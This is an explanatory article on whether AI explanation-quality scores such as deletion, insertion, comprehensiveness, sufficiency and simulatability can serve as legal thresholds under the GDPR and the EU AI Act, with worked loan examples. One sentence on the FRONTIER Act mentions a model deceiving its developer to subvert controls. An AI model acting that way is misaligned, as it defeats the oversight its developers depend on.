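# Measuring explanation quality as a legal test for AI interpretability: faithfulness, simulatability and completeness scores

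## What explanations of AI models are, and what the law asks of them

An explanation of an AI model is any account of why the model gave a particular output. Explanation scores are numbers that rate such accounts, for instance by how closely an account matches the model's computation or how well a reader can use it to predict the model's output on a new input. Researchers in explainable AI and interpretability, the fields that study how models arrive at their outputs, devised most of these scores to compare explanation methods. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to explain what their AI systems do, but have mostly not specified how to check the explanations. One obvious approach is for a regulator to choose a score, set a minimum, and treat anything below it as a violation of the law. Whether this is a good idea depends partly on the scores and partly on what a company must explain,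 to whom, and for what purpose.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and lends when the estimate is 0.50 or more. The average applicant gets 0.62. One applicant gets 0.41, and the bank turns her down.

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to the output. Here a feature is a field on the application form; in other models it may be a word or a pixel. Her attribution might be missed payments −0.14, debts −0.09, short time at current address −0.05 and income +0.07. These add up to −0.21, the whole gap between her estimate and the average applicant's. Some methods give numbers that don't add up to the gap, and others give only a ranking. Numbers like hers also depend on whom she is compared with. If the analyst had chosen the typical successful applicant instead of the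 average one, the attribution would have been different, even though the model was the same.

If the bank's model is a language model, which takes in text and produces text, it can also explain in writing that, for example, the application fails because of recent missed payments and high debts relative to income. This kind of explanation is the easiest for a borrower to read, but it is also the least closely connected to the calculation. The model has trained on many human accounts of refused loans, so it can produce a sensible one whatever features drove its estimate.

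A circuit is a subset of a network's internal parts and connections that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Here it might be the few components that pick out the missed-payments entry and pass it to the part of the network that sets the estimate. Researchers look for circuits largely by ablation, in which they switch off a part of the network by replacing its value and check whether the output changes. The result is a sort of wiring diagram, which is useful to an engineer and perhaps to an auditor, but of very little use to the applicant.

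*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), a joint legal and technical analysis built around a hospital system, classifies explanation methods in three useful ways. Local methods explain one output, while global methods explain the model's overall behaviour. Some methods need access to a model's internal structure, while others work from outside on any model. Post-hoc methods explain an opaque model, while ante-hoc methods start with a model simple enough to read directly, such as a table of points for each answer on the form. The attribution above is local, and an outsider who could query the model might be able to compute it. The circuit requires access to the model's internals and describes something the network does across many applications. Some legal duties concern a single decision and others the whole system, so a good explanation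 can still be the wrong kind for a particular duty.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the bank's model had marked the applicant down mostly for her postcode, because earlier borrowers from her district defaulted more often. The rationale about missed payments would still satisfy a loan officer, but it would mislead the applicant, who might spend a year clearing her arrears, apply again from the same address, and be refused again. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If a model lowered its estimate for people who fill in the form in capital letters, an explanation giving that reason would look ridiculous, but the fault would lie in the model rather than the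 explanation.

Asking people to rate how good explanations seem therefore measures plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to measure because an analyst can read every number inside a network and still not have the reasons for an output in a form that can be compared with an explanation. So researchers measure faithfulness indirectly, by changing something, such as the input or a part of the network, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation would lead them to expect.

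### The GDPR right and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Courts have already considered the difference between a faithful account and a merely presentable one. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people subject to automated decisions the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase means.

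A mobile telephone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. The company gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court held in 2019 that this information was insufficient. The company added nothing, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and CK went back to court. The Vienna court then noted that the information supplied to CK, including the score, showed her to have very good credit standing, whereas the profiling on which the operator relied had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court saw clear indications that the explanation was contrary to the facts.

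The Vienna court's expert proposed that Dun & Bradstreet hand over the personal data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest. The Court of Justice instead held that a person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because a layperson could not follow it. An operator must explain its system even if the system is complex. If the real profiling gave a different result from the one CK received, the company must explain how the real result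 came about.

The phrase "actually applied" is as close as any of the legal texts considered here comes to requiring faithfulness. Intelligible form is a separate requirement, and a company can meet one without meeting the other. For example, a bank might score applicants with a simple table of points that fully describes its model. Sending applicants the table would still not meet the bank's duty if they could not understand it.

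The Court also suggested that a national court might accept it as sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An inspector can check this kind of statement. If the bank tells the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payments, the inspector can blank that field and run the model again. The attribution alone may not predict the result. Adding back the 0.14 attributed to missed payments would take her score from 0.41 to 0.55, well above the approval threshold, but in a model whose features interact, the rerun might give 0.48, which would make the bank's statement false.

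Checking an explanation requires access to the model, and companies often claim that the information is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the allegedly protected information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests case by case. It also ruled that Austria could not exclude the right of access whenever a trade secret was at stake. European supervisory authorities and courts may therefore already see inside a model when the applicant may not, and they would be the natural choice to run a test if a sound one existed.

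### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The GDPR right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act, a product-safety law in force since August 2024, is broader. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. In the loan example, a software company might be the provider and the bank the deployer.

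Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13*, providers must make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". They must also supply instructions that include, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. At a bank, a loan officer has to understand that output.

The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what must go into a provider's technical documentation, which authorities and outside assessors read. Point 2(b) requires a description of "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", along with what the system optimises for and the relevance of its different parameters. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. Both points concern the system as a whole, so an attribution for one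 refused applicant would hardly satisfy point 2(b), while a circuit, or some other account of what the model does across cases, is at least the right kind of explanation.

*Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission text) lets a person demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the system's role in a decision and the main grounds for it. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system in one of the areas listed in Annex III, with one exception, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide this right elsewhere. When a model alone refuses a loan, the GDPR already provides most of this right, so Article 86 matters mainly when a loan officer makes the decision using the model's estimate.

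These AI Act duties have little practical force yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, kept the wording of Article 13, Article 86 and Annex IV but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards that were to spell out the duties.

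The European Union's *Article 86* keeps its start date of 2 August 2026 because it sits outside the postponed chapter. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in that chapter. While the amendment was still a proposal, the Commission told national delegations in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that no system is high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 binds no one until then. As a result, no one can use the right it grants before December 2027.

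The amended Act also leaves a gap for older systems. Its rules apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect only if the design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore still refuse applicants in 2028 using a scoring model that went on sale in 2026, has not changed since and has no Annex IV file. The GDPR would still apply wherever the decision is fully automated.

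### Whether any of these texts sets a number

The European texts require explanation but set no numerical standard for it. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's level of accuracy "including its metrics", but for interpretability it uses only the phrases "sufficiently transparent" and "an appropriate type and degree". Hummel and colleagues criticise the Act as a whole on similar grounds, arguing that it sets obligations without concrete technical requirements. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment also contains no test that an expert could run and report as a figure.

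Point 2(g) of Annex IV requires providers to document the "metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements", which include Article 13. A provider that used an explanation score to show compliance would therefore have to document it. Point 4 also requires providers to describe why their performance metrics are appropriate. But the provider would choose the explanation score, and no provision sets a passing score.

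By contrast, the FRONTIER Act, an American bill on the most capable general-purpose models, uses many numerical thresholds. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the July 2026 version of the bill. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Its top tier of duties falls on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending. It defines catastrophic risk by 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The summary does not mention interpretability, either as a number or as a duty. The transparency in the bill's title means publishing safety frameworks, audit reports and facts about a model's capabilities and risks. However, the incidents developers would have to report include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls,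 and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that with confidence without a trustworthy account of why the model acted as it did.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI proposes six minimum conditions for a federal law, including testing before release and independent assurance. None concerns how a model reaches its outputs, and ARI does not ask Congress to require interpretability.

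### What a threshold demands of a measurement

A legal threshold is a score that a system must reach to comply with a statute, regulation or binding standard. Legislators have so far used words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" for explanations instead of setting such a threshold. A court can interpret these words to suit the case before it. A fixed score would apply the same way in every case, so whoever sets it has to get the measurement right beforehand.

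A valid measurement must measure what the legal duty is for. The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. BEUC, the European consumer federation, argues similarly in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. A valid score for either purpose would have to be higher for explanations that help people find and contest mistakes. Article 13 is instead meant to help a deployer's staff interpret outputs and use them properly, and point 2(b) of Annex IV is about the general logic of a system. One score is unlikely to suit all of these. For example, a pure faithfulness score is relevant to the "actually applied" part of the Dun & Bradstreet test but doesn't measure whether CK could have understood the explanation.

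Repeatability means that the same analyst gets the same result when repeating the test. Some variation is unavoidable, because many explanation tests involve chance in selecting inputs or participants. Reproducibility, which is harder to achieve, means that different competent analysts get the same result. Suppose a test of the loan model requires the analyst to delete the missed-payments field. This kind of model needs a value in every field, so the analyst has to substitute another value, called the baseline value. One analyst might use zero, while another uses the average for all applicants, reasoning soundly that zero missed payments counts in an applicant's favour and so doesn't represent missing information. Even if each analyst gets the same result every time, the two may still disagree about whether the bank has broken the law. Mahale (2026) writes in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a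 study that turned circuits into draft Annex IV statements, that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Regulators can accept an imperfect score more easily than one that changes with the analyst the company hires.

The company will usually help hire the tester or run the test itself. Hummel and colleagues describe two ways a high-risk system can get its certificate under the AI Act. Either an accredited outside body assesses the system, or the provider certifies its own compliance. If a provider can raise a score by picking favourable settings or adjusting the model to suit the test, the score will drift upwards once money depends on it, without the explanations getting any better. Resistance to gaming is therefore a separate requirement for a legal test, because a score that is reliable in a research paper, where nobody gains much by inflating it, can become useless when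 the law relies on it.

The regulator must also justify the cut-off. If the law requires a score of 80, a company that scored 79 will ask why the cut-off isn't 75, and the regulator needs an answer based on a practical effect, for example that loan officers begin to misread the model's estimates when the score falls below 80. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is open to the same challenge, since nobody supposes that danger begins at exactly that point. But a developer can count operations, and a second person who counts them should get about the same total. With an explanation score, the regulator would have to justify how the score is calculated as well as where the cut-off is set.

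Finally, the test must be affordable, because the AI Act covers start-ups as well as large banks. The 2026 amendment specifically lets smaller firms file their Annex IV documentation on a simplified form, and a test that takes a team of specialists several months would be hard to reconcile with that. The test must also work on the systems the law covers, whatever their size and design, so a method that researchers have only made work on small networks does not yet qualify.

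### A worked example of measurement error

Even a valid score that nobody games will misjudge systems near the limit, and the size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose the limit is 80 on a scale of 100. Suppose too that repeated measurements of one system scatter around its true score, meaning the average over very many measurements, in a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5. A system with a true score of 82 complies with the law. It fails the test whenever the measurement comes out more than 2 points too low, which is 0.4 of a standard deviation:

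P(measured score < 80) = Φ((80 − 82) / 5) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The lawful system fails about 34% of the time and, by symmetry, an unlawful system with a true score of 78 passes equally often.

To limit its risk of failing to 5%, a provider would need a true score of about 88, well above the legal minimum. If the regulator instead wanted no more than a 5% chance of passing a system whose true score is below 80, it would have to require a measured score of about 88, and the system with a true score of 82 would then fail about 89% of the time.

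Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation to 2.5 and cuts the compliant system's risk of failing to about 21%. Getting that risk below 5% takes seventeen measurements. Averaging helps this much only if the errors are independent. If most of the scatter comes from analysts' differing choices, such as which baseline value to use, one analyst who repeats the measurement will make the same choice each time, and the average will be no closer to the truth than a single measurement. If a company may instead run the test five times in private and file the best result, a system with a true score of 78 will pass about 88% of the time.

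## Deletion and insertion tests for input attributions

Different attribution methods often give different answers about the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A bank explaining a refused loan could therefore choose among several lists of reasons, and an inspector would need a way to tell which list matches the model. Deletion and insertion tests are the most popular way to do this. They require only the attribution and the ability to run the model on altered inputs, so the inspector doesn't need volunteers or a set of correct answers.

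### How the scores work

If an attribution is right about which features matter most, removing those features first should change the output fastest. In a deletion test, the analyst replaces features with baseline values one at a time, from most to least important, and records the model's output after each replacement until all have been replaced. The deletion score is the area under the curve of these outputs. A low score is good, because it means the output fell quickly.

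Write d for the number of features and x(i) for the input after the analyst has replaced the top i of them, so that x(0) is the original input. Joining the recorded outputs with straight lines gives:

Deletion = (1/d) × Σ [f(x(i−1)) + f(x(i))] / 2, summed from i = 1 to d

An insertion test runs the other way. The analyst starts with an input made up entirely of baseline values (for an image, often a blurred copy) and restores the original features in order of importance. If z(i) is the input with only the top i features restored:

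Insertion = (1/d) × Σ [f(z(i−1)) + f(z(i))] / 2, summed from i = 1 to d

Here a high score is good, because the output should recover quickly.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are simpler, and researchers use them mostly for text. The explanation picks out a set of features R, such as the five highest-ranked words, and the analyst makes a single cut:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

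In both formulas, f is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A high comprehensiveness score means the answer depended on the chosen words. A low sufficiency score means those words were nearly enough to produce the answer by themselves.

Researchers do not all follow these usual definitions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the two, measuring sufficiency by removing the top words and comprehensiveness by removing everything else. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) averages the drop over every successive deletion and divides it by the original output. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, treats high sufficiency as desirable. If a regulation required "a sufficiency of at least 0.8" without giving the formula, different companies would interpret it in opposite ways.

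Unlike the four scores, which all use one fixed model, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) involves training new models. The analyst masks, say, the top-ranked 30% of features in the data, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after masking a random 30%. If the attribution method is good, masking its top-ranked features should reduce accuracy more than random masking does. In the companion test, Keep And Retrain, the new model gets only the top-ranked features and should still learn the task.

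An important objection to deletion tests is that a model may behave oddly on inputs with parts removed. Retraining deals with this because the new model has seen such inputs throughout its training. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests for this reason, though every point on the curve requires a full training run. ROAR is still a poor fit for most legal duties. It grades an attribution method over a whole dataset, using models other than the one that refused the loan, so an inspector cannot use it to check whether one applicant's explanation was right. And if two fields carry similar information, the new model can learn to use one when the other is missing. An attribution that correctly named the field the bank's model relied on might then score no better than chance.

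### Two baseline values, two winners

Suppose a model computes f = 3a + 2b from two features, a and b. For one input, a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, so the output is 2.7. Across the population, a averages 0.4 and b averages 0.1. One explanation ranks a as more important than b, and another ranks b first.

With zero as the baseline value, deleting a takes the output from 2.7 to 1.2, and deleting b as well takes it to 0. The deletion score is ½ × [(2.7 + 1.2)/2 + (1.2 + 0)/2] = 1.275. The other results follow in the same way:

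| Baseline value | Feature ranked first | Outputs during deletion | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | a | 2.7, 1.2, 0 | 1.275 | 1.425 |
| Zero | b | 2.7, 1.5, 0 | 1.425 | 1.275 |
| Average | a | 2.7, 2.4, 1.4 | 2.225 | 1.875 |
| Average | b | 2.7, 1.7, 1.4 | 1.875 | 2.225 |

The explanation that ranks a first scores better than the other on both tests when the baseline is zero, and worse on both when the baseline is the average, even though the model and the two explanations are the same in each case.

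Replacing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its distance from the baseline value. With a baseline of zero, a contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and b contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. With the average as the baseline, a contributes only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, because its value in this input is nearly typical, while b contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The zero baseline shows which feature makes up more of the output, and the average baseline shows which feature sets this input apart from a typical one. Both are useful to know, so repeating the test more carefully would not settle which explanation is better.

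### What happens with real image models

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect in the two-feature example also appears in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Their main model was ResNet50, a widely used network that scans an image with small filters. They repeated the work on a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and processes them together.

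They scored more than 15 attribution methods with the deletion test on over 2,000 images, then repeated the test with other baselines, 11 in all. Some baselines replaced the chosen pixels with a single value, such as zero or the average colour of the dataset. Others used random noise, shuffled the pixels, or scrambled the image's frequencies. In total, they generated more than 20,000 explanations.

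The ranking of methods under deletion changed greatly with the baseline on both models. Picard and colleagues note that someone could choose a baseline that favours a particular method. Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50, over 14,000 explanations, and somewhat less steady on the vision transformer.

They also proved that the problem does not come from the complexity of neural networks. They worked out exactly which attribution methods get the best possible score on a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With a zero baseline, the methods that rank features by weight times value score best. On a linear model, these include Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE, which otherwise work quite differently. When the baseline instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted feature, Picard and colleagues conclude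 that Saliency and SmoothGrad score best, because they rank features by weight alone.

The second proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 averages one half, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average. In the example above, adding noise to a first raises the expected output from 2.7 to 4.2 and then 5.2, while adding it to b first raises it to 3.7 and then 5.2. The order that starts with the smaller weight therefore gives the lower area, and this is the reverse of Saliency's order. Correcting the sign does not fix the deletion test, because no single ranking rule can be best under both this noise and a zero baseline. The best ranking depends only on the weights under this noise, but on both the weights and the input's values with a zero baseline.

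The proofs also suggest a kind of circularity, since an attribution method that measures importance by setting features to zero will naturally do well on a test that does the same. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, a study of medical image models, criticize such scores in general for this. They argue that when a test works much like the explainer, it mostly measures how similar the two are, and relying on it means treating the test itself as the truth.

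### Inputs the model has never seen

Deletion and insertion tests routinely produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the model's training data and may make the model behave erratically. A photograph with 40% of its pixels set to black does not look like any photograph in ImageNet. With the loan model, an analyst who sets income to zero and leaves the debt-to-income field at 0.4 has entered a combination of values that no real applicant could have.

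If deleting a feature lowers the model's output, the feature may have mattered, or the model may have reacted badly to a strange input. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who devised ROAR, that the second reason can account for all of an attribution's apparent faithfulness.

Picard and colleagues measured how much of the deletion and insertion scores came from images unlike the training data. At each step, they measured the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data. This makes sense because a deletion test starts with the intact photograph, while an insertion test starts with all of it removed.

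This also explains why insertion rankings were so steady. The test starts with something like a grey square or a field of static, and the methods that do best are those whose first few pixels make the image resemble the ones the model was trained on. Much the same methods do best whichever starting image is used. Insertion would therefore do fairly well if a regulator only checked whether different analysts got the same ranking. But that agreement would largely reflect how the model handles damaged images, while the legal question is about its decision on an ordinary one.

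Ideally, a baseline would remove information without making the image unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues tested whether any existing baseline does this. They measured removal by how far the model's output scores fell as the baseline replaced the image, and compared this with the image's distance from the training data. None of the standard baselines did well on both measures. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. When the researchers gave ResNet50 images containing only the baseline, it confidently assigned many of them to a class, so replacing a dog with such a baseline may add weak evidence for something else.

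Using another AI model to fill the gap with realistic content doesn't solve the problem either. Picard and colleagues take the well-known case of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A faithful attribution marks the snow as important. But when the analyst deletes the snow, the image generator puts it back, because the rest of the picture shows a dog outdoors in winter. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. In another of their examples, one attribution selected pixels at random and another selected them in a structured way. The generator produced nearly the same picture for both, so their deletion scores would be identical.

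### Faithfulness scores that contradict each other

Even if everyone agreed on a baseline, they would still have to choose a score. Suppose an applicant has missed payments, high debts and a short time at her current address, and a model gives her a 0.9 probability of default. The model starts from 0.1, adds 0.4 for missed payments, high debts or both, and adds another 0.4 if at least one of those problems is combined with a short time at the address. "Removing" a problem means giving that field a harmless value.

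One explanation names her missed payments. If the analyst keeps only that problem, the output is 0.5, so the sufficiency score is 0.4. If she removes it, the high debts still have the same effect, so the output stays at 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0. Another explanation names the short time at her address. Keeping only that problem gives an output of 0.1 and a sufficiency score of 0.8, while removing it lowers the output to 0.5, for a comprehensiveness of 0.4. The missed payments are therefore the better explanation by sufficiency, where lower is better, but the address is the better one by comprehensiveness, where higher is better. The two scores disagree even though no input is out-of-distribution and no one has made a mistake.

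Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and between either of them and a third score called infidelity. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the size of changes in the output. The analyst makes many small changes to the input, multiplies each change by the feature's attribution to get a predicted effect, and averages the squared error:

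Infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

For f = 3a + 2b, an attribution of 3 to a and 2 to b predicts every change in f exactly, so its infidelity is 0, the best possible score. But because it ranks a first, it scores worse on the deletion test, with the average as baseline, than an attribution of 0.3 to a and 1.0 to b, which has high infidelity.

The same kind of conflict occurs in practice. Sarpong and Commey describe a study by Richard Tomsett and colleagues in which the attribution method that ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another. *Lost in Interpretation* discusses evidence that can support a prediction very well on its own, even though the model could have reached the same answer without it. It treats this as a sign of a tidy summary that doesn't reflect what the model used.

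*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to compare methods on text, and describes both scores as widely adopted and recognised as reliable. They are widely adopted, and they may be good enough for a researcher choosing between two methods for one model, with everything else held fixed. Deciding whether a company has broken the law is a much harder task.

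Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight faithfulness scores in a common form and find that the scores are based on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. A list of reasons might mean that the output depended on these features, that these features were enough to produce it, or that the numbers can be used to predict what would happen if the features changed. Each claim needs its own test, and "the explanation must be faithful" does not specify which claim the company is making. On this view, more precise measurement will not end the disagreement, because the scores measure different things. Manna and Sett are more pessimistic and say they know of no universally valid test of faithfulness. For medical images, they would have a physician certify each explanation before the patient sees it.

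### One pass mark for different models

Deletion scores have a further weakness when used to compare different companies' models, as a legal threshold would require. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) studies a close relative of deletion, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in output as features are removed. It shows with toy models that the best and worst achievable scores depend heavily on how the model works, so comparing scores between models can mislead even when each attribution is as good as possible.

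With a zero baseline, the best possible deletion score for f = 3a + 2b on the input above is 1.275. For a second company's model, g = 4a + 0.5b, the best score on the same input is 0.725. If a regulator required a score of 1.0 or less, the second company could pass, but the first would fail even with a perfect ranking. If the limit were 1.5, the first company would pass even with the wrong ranking, which scores 1.425.

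*Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling each score between the model's own best and worst values, which makes results comparable across models. Finding those two values exactly requires knowing the model's output for every combination of deleted features. A form with 20 fields has about a million combinations, which is manageable, but a page of text has far too many to compute. The study identifies the amount of computation as the main problem left to solve. Rescaling also has no effect on the choice of baseline.

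### Attempts to settle the baseline

Researchers have mostly responded by using several baselines or combining several scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, averages its image results over black, the mean colour and a blurred copy. This prevents a method from winning because of one lucky setting, but the average still depends on which baselines are included and how much the methods' scores differ under each. In the worked example, averaging over the two baselines gives a deletion score of 1.75 to the explanation that ranks a first and 1.65 to the one that ranks b first. The second wins only because its score is 0.35 lower with the average baseline and 0.15 higher with the zero baseline.

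Another approach is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, in the hope that their weaknesses will cancel. Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed this difference, which they called Symmetric Relevance Gain, as a more stable score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which tunes attributions directly to do well on these curves, reports the difference for two ways of altering the image, because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such settings. Picard and colleagues tested the difference on 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines and found it about as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suspect that it had looked stable because the original tests left out baselines that remove a lot of information. In the two-feature example, the difference for the explanation that ranks a first is +0.15 with zero as the baseline and −0.35 with the average.

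Picard and colleagues propose giving each model its own baseline, because an image that looks blank to a person may still activate a network. They search for an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, and they require it to have the frequency pattern of natural images. This baseline removes more information than the standard ones and stays closer to the training data.

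This improves on the trade-off, but it would be awkward in a legal test. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, so different analysts might get different images. It also requires access to the network's internals. The images for nine models differed greatly, so the test would vary with each company's system. Deleting pixels more cleanly also doesn't establish that the resulting ranking is correct, because there is no independent record of why the model produced its output. Researchers who ablate parts inside a network must also choose a replacement value.

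The law could instead set the baseline according to the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues explore this for American credit law, which requires lenders to give a refused applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation also gives two examples of acceptable methods, which in effect use different baselines. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the passing score, or below the average for all applicants.

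Researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a procedure for complex models that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their example profile has a favourable value, at the 75th percentile, on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off instead, because the notice is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short of qualifying. This is a better reason for choosing a baseline than any purely technical one, and a regulator could write the choice into a rule.

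In an example from the same paper, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure divides the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would remove all 4 points, and if the lender had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, she would have no reason to check it. Deleting factors one at a time would reveal this. But that method fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because deleting one leaves the penalty in place, so the method assigns no points to either.

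### Corrections for language models

For text, some researchers use a "soft" test instead of cutting words out completely. The analyst keeps each word's internal representation with a probability equal to its importance score, so a word with a score of 0.8 is kept in about 80% of trials. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off between important and unimportant words and was meant to make the altered inputs less unusual for the model.

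Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this kind of test. An attribution method that scores most words highly keeps most of the text, and with most of the text intact, the model will give much the same answer as before. On film reviews, with a small version of the language model Llama, random importance scores kept an average of 80 words. Three established methods that use the model's gradients (its sensitivity to small changes in each word) kept between 18 and 21. Random scores got 0.132 on the soft version of sufficiency, where higher is better, and those three methods got less than 0.09. Only Huang and Chan's own method, which kept 62 words, beat the random scores.

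Their correction adjusts each method's scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text, and repeats the test for shares from 5% to 95%. With this correction, random scores came last on the same film reviews, as they should. No method was clearly best on sufficiency across the five datasets and two models.

The corrected comprehensiveness results are harder to accept, because random scores got 0.466, higher than all eight real methods, on a set of short film-review sentences with a small Mistral model. The methods may be bad at this task, or the test may not distinguish good attributions from bad ones, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which. In most cases, the real methods beat random scores only when the setting for the share of text was above about half. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered representations may still differ from anything natural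 text would produce, so the out-of-distribution problem remains.

### Reporting the choices

The most modest proposal is to make analysts disclose what they did. Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports an attribution. It covers the model and the exact output under study, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the random seeds, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known ways the method can fail. The checklist also includes a sanity check, such as replacing the model's weights with random numbers to confirm that the attribution changes.

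One example is a credit-risk model with 14 fields. Its report lists a baseline of 1,000 reference samples from the training data and an infidelity of 0.012 for a stated amount of noise. It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the attribution understates their joint effect. The report is one paragraph long, so even a small firm could produce one.

With that paragraph, a second analyst could repeat the calculation and check whether another baseline changes the result. The paragraph would fit naturally in a provider's AI Act Annex IV file, which must already describe the metrics used to show compliance. But Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It sets no passing score and lets the company choose both the baseline and the faithfulness measure.

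## Tests of whether an explanation lets someone predict the model

Simulatability is how well someone given an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. If a loan officer understands why the bank's model refused one applicant, she should have a better idea of what it will do with the next. Simulatability tests involve a reader, whereas an attribution can score well on a deletion test even if nobody could use it. A regulator could also use simulatability tests to compare a list of features with a written rationale, which isn't possible with deletion tests because they apply only to attributions.

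### Predicting with and without the explanation

In a forward simulation test, a simulator, which can be a person or a language model, studies examples of the tested model's decisions and then predicts its output on new inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, the simulator sees one input, the tested model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts what the model would do if part of the input changed. A refused loan applicant is doing counterfactual simulation when she tries to work out from her rejection letter whether clearing her arrears would get her the loan.

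The usual score is a difference:

Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

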